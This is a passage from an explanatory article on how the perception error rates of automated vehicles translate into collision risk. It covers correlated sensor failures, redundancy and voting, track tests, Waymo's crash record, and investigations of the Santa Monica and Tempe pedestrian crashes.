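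*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposes counting only runs of errors that last long enough to matter. The rate of runs lasting at least ten frames is the rate of runs lasting at least nine, multiplied by the chance that such a run continues. Suppose a sensor has 60 runs of errors per hour. If each run has a 50% chance of continuing after every frame, runs of ten frames or more occur about once in 8.5 hours (60 × 0.5⁹ = 0.12 per hour). If the chance is 90%, they occur about 23 times per hour. How many frames a run must last to matter depends on the planner and tracker, and was 14 in the example by Salay and colleagues.

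### When misses and danger occur together

The formula assumes that a miss is no more likely in a dangerous situation than in a safe one. In heavy spray, however, drivers brake more often and sensors detect less.

Let κ be the share of time in danger and r the number of times more likely a miss is then than at other times. The share of misses that happen in danger is rκ / (1 − κ + rκ). With κ = 0.199, this gives:

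| Likelihood of a miss in danger, compared with safety | Share of misses in danger | Budget per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 11% | 9.0 |
| The same | 20% | 5.0 |
| 5 times | 55% | 1.8 |
| 20 times | 83% | 1.2 |

If misses are five times as likely in danger, the budget falls from 5 severe misses per million hours to 1.8. The first row is also possible, because a car a short distance ahead is easier to detect than most objects. The table assumes that developers measured the average miss rate over all kinds of driving. If they measured it only in easy traffic, the true collision rate would be five times what they calculated.

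On the motorway, assuming independence can understate collisions by a factor of five at most, because the calculation already counts a fifth of misses as collisions. The possible error is much larger when danger is rarer. If only 0.1% of driving time is dangerous and misses are five times as likely in danger as at other times, there are almost five times as many collisions as calculated. In the worst case, where every miss happens in danger, there are 1,000 times as many.

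A child stepping out from behind a parked van is close to this worst case. The van hides her and also puts her in danger, since a driver who could see her on an empty pavement would have time to slow down. The average miss rate on open roads is almost useless for estimating this risk.

### Hazards that come and go

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) extends the calculation to include what happens after a miss. The model, by researchers at City, University of London and Intel, is a *Markov chain*, in which the car moves between a few states with fixed probabilities. When a hazard arises, the car either notices it or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may pass harmlessly or cause an accident. The car may also notice it late, when it could still cause an accident.

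In the highD recordings, at 100–130 km/h, a hazard began about 18 seconds after the previous one ended and lasted 4.2 seconds on average, which gives about 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours of driving. If the car overlooks one in 10,000, it overlooks about 146. With the probabilities in the paper, roughly one in 9,000 overlooked hazards leads to an accident, so the chance of an accident over the whole period is about 1.6%. Popov and colleagues report almost 2%, and 8% if the car overlooks five in 10,000.

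The step from an overlooked hazard to an accident is the weak point of the calculation. Popov and colleagues had no suitable data for the probabilities at this step, so they assumed them. Oboril and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, treat every severe miss in a dangerous situation as a collision. Both papers use the same recordings and the same five-second rule. They differ partly because Oboril and colleagues count only misses that could cause a severe crash, but the gap between their "all" and Popov and colleagues' "one in 9,000" still leaves the collision rate very uncertain.

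In the model, the risk of an accident also depends heavily on the rest of the car. If the car detects a hazard at once but its response still fails one time in a million, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours rises above 80%. The car responds to nearly all of the 1.5 million hazards, so even this tiny failure rate adds up, and better perception would hardly help.

In the paper's model, an overlooked hazard is equally likely to cause an accident however long the car overlooks it. The length of a miss could therefore hardly have affected safety, and changing the average from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds had no visible effect. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers can estimate this length less precisely, but the finding is misleading because length mattered a great deal in the simulation experiments, where the cars moved and braked.

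### Automated braking without assuming independence

Engineers can calculate the risk under the worst possible dependence between errors, instead of assuming that errors are independent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do this for a car that brakes for stationary obstacles. The car estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle in every frame and brakes as soon as one estimate falls below a threshold.

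Suppose a car at 40 km/h needs 20 metres to stop and should brake once an obstacle is less than 32 metres away. At ten frames per second, it makes at least ten distance estimates over the 12 metres in between. It hits the obstacle only if all of them are too high, which is no more likely than any particular one being too high. If each estimate is too high 10% of the time, the risk of a collision is therefore at most 10%, however strongly the errors are related.

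To prove that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that errors are independent. This is the most favourable case that can reasonably be expected, since an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely. Allowing for one extra estimate, the risk in the example is then at least 0.1¹¹, or one in 100 billion. So a per-frame error rate of 10% can mean hitting one obstacle in ten or almost none, depending only on how errors in successive frames are related.

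The pessimistic limit can still be useful if the detector is good at one particular distance. In a worked example, the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. A car that encounters less than one obstacle per 100 km meets this target if its last estimate before the braking point fails less than once in 1,000 approaches.

The test may understate the detector's error rate, and the road survey may understate the number of obstacles. These risks add up, so if they are 8% and 2%, the result holds with 90% confidence. Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate how much data is needed for a target ten times stricter, one collision per million km. If the true rates are half the permitted ones, an 80% chance of passing each test requires about 15,900 detector samples and 26,500 km of road survey. Showing that the target is met by driving alone would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision.

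Vaicenavicius and colleagues say the example is deliberately simple. No one is driving behind the car, so false alarms are harmless. In real traffic, a car that braked for a single estimate would make many dangerous stops. If it waits until the estimates from several frames agree, one good estimate is no longer enough, and the developers have to find a limit for the whole sequence.

### What a second sensor adds

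Suppose two channels, such as a camera and a lidar with separate software, each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.01% of pedestrians. If each channel has a miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a pedestrian is p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation | Both channels miss | Improvement over one channel |
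|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 2 times |
| 1 | 1% | none |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be if the channels erred independently. When p is small, the chance of a joint miss is close to ρp, so at that correlation a second channel cuts misses at most tenfold, however accurate the channels are. If each channel missed only one pedestrian in a million, both would miss about one in ten million, compared with one in a trillion if their errors were independent.

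Correlation usually comes from *common-cause failure*, in which one circumstance makes several channels fail together. Suppose a parked van hides one pedestrian in 1,000 from both channels, and each channel also misses about 0.9% independently. Each channel still misses 1% in total, and both miss the same pedestrian 0.108% of the time, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.1. A shared cause for a tenth of each channel's misses is enough to produce this rate of joint failure.

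A van that hides a child from a car's camera also hides her from a lidar beside the camera and from any other sensor on the car that needs a clear line of sight, so adding more such sensors would not reveal her.

Errors can be highly correlated even without an obstruction. Onyenweaku and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of one detector, and the copies shared many of their misses. In the statistical model that Berk and colleagues use, this overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. Detectors with different designs can also fail together. All five that Vassilev and colleagues (2026) tested missed a partly hidden stop sign. Both results are evidence against relying on several networks with the same kind of input, but the detectors all used camera images, so neither result measures the correlation between a camera and a radar.

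### Voting among three sensors

With three sensors, developers have to choose how many must report an object before the planner receives it. Berk and colleagues describe the trade-off. If each sensor independently misses 1% of objects and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases with no object, the results are:

| Sensors that must report the object | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
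| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces both kinds of error. Berk and colleagues calculated that under this rule each sensor could make 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours and the system would still meet a target of one dangerous error per billion hours, but this assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the same formulas give a limit of only about four errors per billion hours for each sensor, so combining three sensors reduces the error rate less than fourfold.

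The calculation also assumes that all three sensors are working properly. Cameras are weaker at night, and dirt can disable a lidar. Berk and colleagues suggest allowing for this by, for example, assuming three sensors for 80% of the time and two for the other 20%. If the rule still requires two reports, the car misses an object whenever either of the two remaining sensors does, which is about 2% of the time. The average miss rate rises from 0.03% to 0.42%, and nearly all of it comes from the periods with a sensor missing. During those periods, the car could accept a single report, which would cause more false alarms, or stop driving itself until the sensor recovers.

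### Testing each channel separately

In the paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed three redundant sensing systems that decide by majority vote. They argued that developers could then show an error probability of one in a billion by testing each system separately on roughly 100,000 examples, instead of testing the combination on about a billion.

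The argument assumes only that joint errors are no more common than a fixed multiple of what independence would predict, not that the systems are fully independent. The reason given is that bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while metal objects that confuse radar do not confuse a camera.

This works only if the fixed multiple is fairly small. If two systems each err once in 100,000 cases and a tenth of their errors have a shared cause, they err together about once in a million cases. That is 10,000 times as often as if their errors were independent, and 1,000 times the target rate.

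Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software also applies to redundant sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each make one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and developers want to show that the radar errs in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases where the camera does. By the 3/n rule, they need to observe 3,000 camera errors, none shared by the radar, which takes three million hours. Showing directly that joint errors occur less than once in a million hours takes just as long, so testing the sensors separately saves no time unless the developers have other evidence that the errors are independent.

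Physical differences between sensors are evidence that their errors are independent, but measuring the remaining dependence is an unsolved problem, according to Berk and colleagues. Developers can learn something about it by studying minor errors, which are more common, or by staging fog and low sun on a test track and counting how often the sensors fail together. Neither method covers a shared cause of failure that nobody has thought of.

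Even a single channel can take a long time to test. For a target of one error per ten million hours, Berk and colleagues (2017) calculate that the channel would need to run for 19.2 million hours without an error. In a region where it snows 5% of the time, 960,000 of those hours should be in snow.

The share of passing designs that miss the target can also be much higher than the test's 5% significance level. Suppose 20 of 100 sensor designs meet the target, a good design passes the test half the time, and a bad one passes 5% of the time. On average, ten of the 20 good designs and four of the 80 bad ones pass, so 29% of the designs that pass do not meet the target.

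### Estimating errors from disagreement

To count a sensor's errors, testers normally need to know what was really there, and labelling this by hand is slow. Berk and colleagues developed a method that uses only the sensors' own outputs, so developers could apply it to data from a fleet of customers' cars.

With three sensors, there are eight possible combinations of "object" and "no object". The method records how often each combination occurs, then finds the miss and false-alarm rates that best explain those frequencies. For example, if one sensor often reports nothing while the other two report an object, that sensor probably misses many objects. In a test on simulated data, where the researchers knew the true rates, the method recovered them approximately.

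This works only if the method uses the right assumption about how the sensors' errors are related. In a simpler case with two sensors and no false alarms, each sensor detects 900 out of 1,000 pedestrians.

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect | 810 | 855 |
| Only the first detects | 90 | 45 |
| Only the second detects | 90 | 45 |
| Neither detects | 10 | 55 |

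An analyst without labels cannot see the last row. When the misses are independent, the first sensor detects 810 of the second's 900 pedestrians, which correctly implies a miss rate of 10%. In the second column, the first sensor detects 855 of the 900, so an analyst who assumes independence estimates a miss rate of 5%. The same analyst would conclude that about two pedestrians were missed by both sensors, when the actual number is 55.

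Disagreement between sensors therefore helps find the weaknesses of a single sensor, but it is a poor guide to the errors that redundancy fails to prevent. If a van hides a child from every sensor on the car, there is no disagreement to detect. Berk and colleagues say that the method needs an adequate model of the dependence between sensor errors, which has to come from labelled data or from physics. A fleet could collect some labels with little effort, since a person who steps out a second later must have been behind the van in the earlier frames.

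### Six channels on a freight train

A driverless freight train can make more use of redundancy than a car, because it can usually stop safely when its sensors give conflicting readings. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates the risk for a train that travels at up to 120 km/h and detects obstacles with cameras alone.

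The design has three modules with two channels each. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either channel detects an obstacle, the module reports it. A *voter*, a component that compares the three modules' outputs, brakes the train unless all three report a clear track. The train therefore fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

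The calculation has three steps:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so both channels in a module miss 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%.
2. All three modules miss 0.0016³, or about four obstacles in a billion.
3. The train meets an obstacle, or has degraded camera data, twice a day. This gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour.

The limit that the researchers adopt for such a train is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design appears to be almost 300 times better than necessary. A single module would be far too unreliable, with about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous misses per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.)

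Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the system could already be certified with an acceptable risk. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. At two obstacles a day, the limit allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 obstacles. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles, or about 33,000 of those 830,000, so all six can share at most one of those 33,000 misses. Dark objects on the track at night could easily cause more shared misses than that, since every channel relies on a camera looking in the same direction.

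The researchers expect the cameras to recognise fog, snow and sandstorms and stop the train. For other shared causes of error, they propose a statistical test. An algorithm identifies which pixels each channel relied on, and the test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. They report no results from the test, and it may not show whether the channels' errors are related. Two channels that correctly detect a fallen tree should both rely on the pixels that show the tree, so their pixels would be related even if their errors were not.

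Counting joint misses on labelled images of obstacles would be a more direct test. If the channels in a module are independent, they should miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacles together, while a correlation of 0.1 would raise this to about 400 × 0.136, or 54. That difference is easy to detect, but confirming the figure for all six channels would take about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest adding other types of sensor, such as radar and lidar, to reduce the risk further. These could still detect an obstacle that all the cameras miss in the dark.

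## Track tests, fleet records and crash investigations

The reliability calculations estimate how many collisions will follow from a given perception error rate, while track tests, fleet records and crash investigations document what real cars did. Testers can repeat a dangerous situation exactly on a track, but they can stage only a few such situations. Fleet records cover millions of miles but rarely include the cause of a crash. Investigators can often find the cause, but they have to examine each crash individually.

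### A child behind parked cars

Euro NCAP, the organisation behind Europe's star ratings for new cars, tests how a car responds to a child who comes out from behind parked cars. Testers park two cars beside a track and move a child-sized dummy out from behind them at 5 km/h. The car under test approaches at between 10 and 60 km/h, timed so that the middle of its front will hit the dummy unless it brakes. The American emergency-braking rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, contains nearly the same test, with a top speed of 50 km/h.

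To pass the American test, a car must not touch the dummy, whereas the scoring that Euro NCAP used until 2025 also gave points to cars that slowed before hitting it. A car tested at up to 40 km/h earned more points the more speed it lost, and a car tested above 40 km/h earned the points if it slowed by at least 20 km/h. A car that slowed from 27 to 10 km/h before hitting the dummy would fail the American test but earn some of the European points.

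The top speeds are close to the limit of what braking can achieve. Suppose the parked cars are 1 metre from the side of the test car, which is 1.8 metres wide. The dummy then moves 1.9 metres between coming into view and reaching the middle of the car's path, which takes 1.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would cover 19 metres in that time. The sight-distance formula gives a stopping distance of 18 metres, assuming a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², which leaves about a metre to spare. At 60 km/h, the car would hit the dummy at about 19 km/h.

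The dummy in both tests represents a running child but moves at 5 km/h, an adult's walking pace. If it moved at 4 m/s, as a running child can, a car approaching at 50 km/h would still hit it at about 45 km/h. A pass therefore shows that the car detects a child quickly and brakes hard, but not that 50 km/h is a safe speed past a row of parked cars.

### How much a pass proves

Every test uses the same dummy, parked cars and timing, so if one tested car stops and another doesn't, the difference comes from the tested cars. The weakness is the small number of runs. Suppose a car avoids the dummy at all nine speeds from 10 to 50 km/h, in steps of 5. If we treat the runs as independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 28%. The true rate is probably much lower, but showing that requires other evidence.

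Developers also know in advance what the dummy looks like. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published the results of night-time tests with an adult dummy in different clothes. A Honda and a Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, and the Honda did not slow down when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on a road worker's jacket. A Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one run. The strips help human drivers see a person, but they evidently did not help the Honda's detector, and a test with only a plainly dressed dummy would not have revealed this.

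Fewer results have been published for tests in which the child is hidden at first. In 2019 the American Automobile Association drove four new cars at 20 mph (32 km/h) towards a child dummy that came out from between two parked cars, and the cars hit it 89% of the time. Those cars are now several generations old. For newer cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the American rule, gives only a general description of preliminary tests on model-year 2025 cars. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

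### False alarms on the track and on the road

A car could pass every pedestrian test by braking for everything, so FMVSS No. 127 includes two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches, which can give a strong radar reflection. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. In both tests, the car approaches at 80 km/h and must not automatically brake at more than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s².

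These are two of many things that can trigger needless braking. *NHTSA*, an article in the American trucking magazine Land Line, lists others that truck drivers have reported, including the shadow of an overpass and a guardrail on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating one make of truck since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The rule does not cover heavy trucks, but cars also encounter shadows and guardrails, and the false-alarm tests include neither.

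The imbalance matters because the cost-based threshold trades missed obstacles against false alarms. A rule that forbids any contact with the dummy gives developers a strong reason to make cars brake on weaker evidence. Two staged tests give them a much weaker reason to avoid false alarms, although customers' dislike of sudden braking is another reason. NHTSA has now asked carmakers and the public for data on false braking and the risks it creates.

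### The delay to the American rule

NHTSA issued its automatic emergency braking rule in May 2024, with a deadline of September 2029 for nearly all new cars and light trucks. Later that year, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) amended the rule to correct an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian. A court challenge is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), a review of the dispute by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

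On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 deadline to September 2031 for major carmakers and September 2032 for small ones. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the current deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change. Land Line reports that the agency doubts all new cars can comply by 2029 and worries that carmakers couldn't sell those that don't.

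Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group finds it odd that the government is also speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too.

The weaknesses NHTSA describes at high speed and in low light do not obviously apply to the hidden-child test, which is run in daylight at up to 50 km/h. They are a better argument for postponing the hardest tests than for postponing all of them, but the agency has not published enough results to settle the point. NHTSA also delayed its own consumer ratings of pedestrian braking from model year 2026 to 2027, after carmakers complained that it had not published test procedures for another part of the programme, on how cars protect pedestrians in a crash (Shepardson,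 2025).

The rule also applies over a wider range of speeds than its tests cover. The 45 mph (72 km/h) figure that Perez gives for pedestrians is the speed up to which the system must respond to a person. The car has to avoid contact completely only at the lower test speeds.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the largest record of driverless travel in the United States. It compares the number of crashes per mile in its own fleet with the number for human drivers in the same cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) gives the company's estimates through the end of 2025:

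| Type of crash | Waymo's estimate, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed | 83% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 92% fewer |

Newer figures cover only Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 67 million miles there without a crash causing serious or fatal injury. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 11 serious-injury crashes over that distance.

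If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, the chance of having no crashes when 11 were expected would be about one in 60,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, the result is consistent with at most three expected crashes, which puts Waymo's rate in Los Angeles at no more than 27% of the human rate, with 95% confidence. The remaining doubt is whether the human benchmark matches the streets, hours and weather in which Waymo's cars drive.

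The record on deaths is much less clear. Waymo says its cars have driven the equivalent of more than 110,000 trips along Route 66, or about 270 million miles. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but the Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car. The company did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison must include these three.

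At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. A count of three fatal crashes is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, while a fleet's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if other vehicles were involved too. So 270 million miles is still too few to tell whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

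Raw crash counts give a different and less useful impression. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. But its fleet was growing quickly, and its reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some of the most minor crashes, which may explain part of the fall. Most of the crashes still in the data are so minor that human drivers would probably not have reported them.

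Researchers quoted by the Los Angeles Times broadly accept that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in most conditions they drive in. Matthew Raifman, of the University of California, Berkeley, adds that this applies only where the cars are allowed to operate today. Other experts point out that those places mostly have mild weather, and sceptics say companies have a reason to underreport or misclassify crashes. William Riggs, of the University of San Francisco, says nobody can yet make the same claim for the industry as a whole.

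### Reading the crash reports one by one

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo car and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
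| Someone else crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault is mixed or unclear | 4 |

The review was independent, but its descriptions of the crashes came from Waymo's own reports to NHTSA. The descriptions support the company's claim that other drivers cause most of its serious crashes, but contain much less information about perception.

A crash that began with a false alarm, for example, can be counted in the first row. In one crash, a Waymo stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In another, the Waymo started to move, stopped again and switched on its hazard lights, and the company gave no reason. The driver behind may have been at fault both times for following too closely, but a perception error could still have caused the Waymo to stop.

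In February 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cyclist who turned left across its path. According to The Robot Report, the car could not detect the cyclist earlier because he or she had been following closely behind another vehicle. In the statistics, this crash looks the same as one in which the detector misses a cyclist in plain view, though the remedies would be different.

### Why crash counts do not give a perception error rate

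Even a complete list of causes would not give the error rate, because the crash rate also depends on how often an error does harm. Suppose two fleets each have one perception-related crash per million miles:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misses per million miles | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share that lead to a crash | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 1 |

Fleet A's detector is 100 times worse. Its cars may drive more slowly or keep more distance, or other road users may get out of their way. If fleet A moved to a busier city or drove faster, its crash rate could rise sharply without any warning in its crash record.

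A company that runs a fleet can measure much more than crashes, because its recordings include the frames in which the system missed a pedestrian it later detected. Kris Kusano, who oversees safety research at Waymo, told the Los Angeles Times that the company looks at every crash and every close call. Outsiders would need the same data, or at least counts of misses by distance, lighting and degree of occlusion, to judge whether a good safety record comes from good perception or from cautious driving.

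Other fleets are smaller, and their operators are more secretive. According to Understanding AI, Tesla removes almost all the important information from the crash reports it files with NHTSA, so Tesla's crashes cannot be reviewed even to the extent that Waymo's can.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

One of the four unclear crashes in the Understanding AI review almost exactly matches the case that the track tests imitate. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

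The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, reconstructed the crash using footage from the car's cameras and one at the school. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the lane opposite the Waymo's. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and started quickly across the road, passing behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path from the left.

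The road was dry and the weather clear. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The Waymo had just let a passenger out in front of the school.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to a model that Waymo describes as peer-reviewed, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. NTSB's preliminary account includes neither the impact speed nor the moment of detection, so these figures so far come only from Waymo.

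If they are right, the girl was completely hidden until she stepped out, so the car made no perception error and a better detector could not have found her sooner. In that case, the crash is a test of how the car drives near places it cannot see into.

### How fast the car should have been going

In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its investigation on 28 January, NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. Waymo's comparison does not answer this question, because its hypothetical human driver is "in this same situation" and so presumably also doing 17 mph when the girl appears.

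A rough calculation shows how much depends on the approach speed. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph covers about 5.9 metres. A human driver who hits her at 14 mph over the same distance must have started braking after about 0.6 seconds, which is quick for someone taken by surprise. If the girl had appeared at the same distance in front of a car going at other speeds, the results would be:

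| Speed when she appeared | Impact speed with a delay of 0.3 s (the Waymo) | Impact speed with a delay of 0.6 s (the attentive human) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, the Waymo would have stopped before it reached her. This holds whatever the exact braking figures, because braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. A human driver at 12 mph would also have stopped in time, but one at the legal limit of 25 mph would have hit her without slowing.

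Waymo's quick reaction probably made the collision much less severe than it would have been with most human drivers. Riggs made a similar argument in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026), noting that many humans speed in school zones and that a faster car would have done more harm. But a driver who expected children to come out between the cars might have gone 2 mph slower, and at that speed a car with Waymo's reactions would have avoided the collision.

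NHTSA says that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NTSB instead describes an ordinary queue at a stop sign. The difference matters because double-parked cars outside a school are a strong sign that children are getting out, whereas drivers pass queues of traffic all the time. A planner that slowed to 15 mph beside every queue would lose far more time than one that did so only beside cars unloading at a school.

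Waymo has answered NHTSA's detailed questions, but the answers are blank in the public copy of its reply. The agency asked how often each car had driven through a school zone, how Waymo maps these zones and sets speeds in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The answers would show whether the planner treats a school at drop-off time differently from any other street, which outsiders cannot tell from a single crash.

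There is no official conclusion yet. The NTSB's account, released in March, was still marked preliminary in September 2026. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no findings from it.

The new investigation in that article concerns cars that passed school buses with flashing red lights. They typically slowed or stopped first, which suggests that they detected the bus and the error came afterward. Waymo recalled its fleet for a software fix in December 2025, but NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Riggs told KQED in January that a fleet should not repeat an error once the company has issued a patch. The school-bus cases are a reason to test each fix instead of assuming it works. Waymo says it has had no citations for passing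 school buses since March 2026.

### People under the car

NHTSA is also looking at what the Waymo did after the impact. The car stopped almost at once and stayed there until a remote assistant directed it to move to the kerb. Choosing the safest response can be hard because it depends on where the person is, and somebody who has fallen against or under a car may be out of view of most of its sensors.

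Understanding AI describes two cases in which a car responded badly. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a woman in front of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. In Arizona in 2025, a teenager opened the door of a moving Waymo and got out. The car ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted it off.

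Moving was wrong in one case and staying still was wrong in the other, so a car that always responds to a collision in the same way will sometimes cause further injury unless it can detect a person beneath it or someone can check through a camera.

### Tempe, March 2018

The car in Santa Monica could not have detected the girl earlier, but a car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The ride-hailing company Uber was testing the car at night with a safety driver at the wheel, and the woman was walking a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the crash among its completed cases.

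NTSB's full report, published in 2019, sets out what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
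| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, although two or three positions are enough to show that someone is moving sideways across a road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. As a result, it tracked an object for over five seconds but predicted only at the end of that time that she was entering the car's path.

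The same weakness appeared in the simulations where the tracker kept losing its record of a crossing pedestrian. Under a benchmark that ignores class, she would have counted as detected in nearly every frame, but under one that requires the right class, she would have counted as missed in every frame, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Neither score would have shown the problem, which was in the link between the classifier and the prediction of movement.

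The software then began a one-second delay, which Uber's engineers had added before any emergency braking so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the danger while the safety driver had a chance to take over. The car was doing about 43 mph when the delay began and 39 mph when it hit her.

The car was about 22 metres away at that point. Under the same braking assumptions as before, it would have hit her at roughly 26 mph even if it had braked immediately. To stop completely, it needed to start braking about 1.8 seconds before impact, and by then it had been detecting her for nearly four seconds. The lost track history therefore made the crash unavoidable, and the delay made it worse.

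Some delay before braking is reasonable. In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, a delay of 0.2 seconds prevented most needless braking. Uber dealt with false alarms by delaying for a full second, in which a car at 43 mph covers 19 metres. This made every real emergency more dangerous, and Uber relied on a human to compensate.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system active, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

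Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. Other developers can check their software for both flaws. Investigations are more useful than statistics for finding such flaws. One crash gives almost no information about how often such cars crash, but this one exposed a fault that could affect every car with the same design.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

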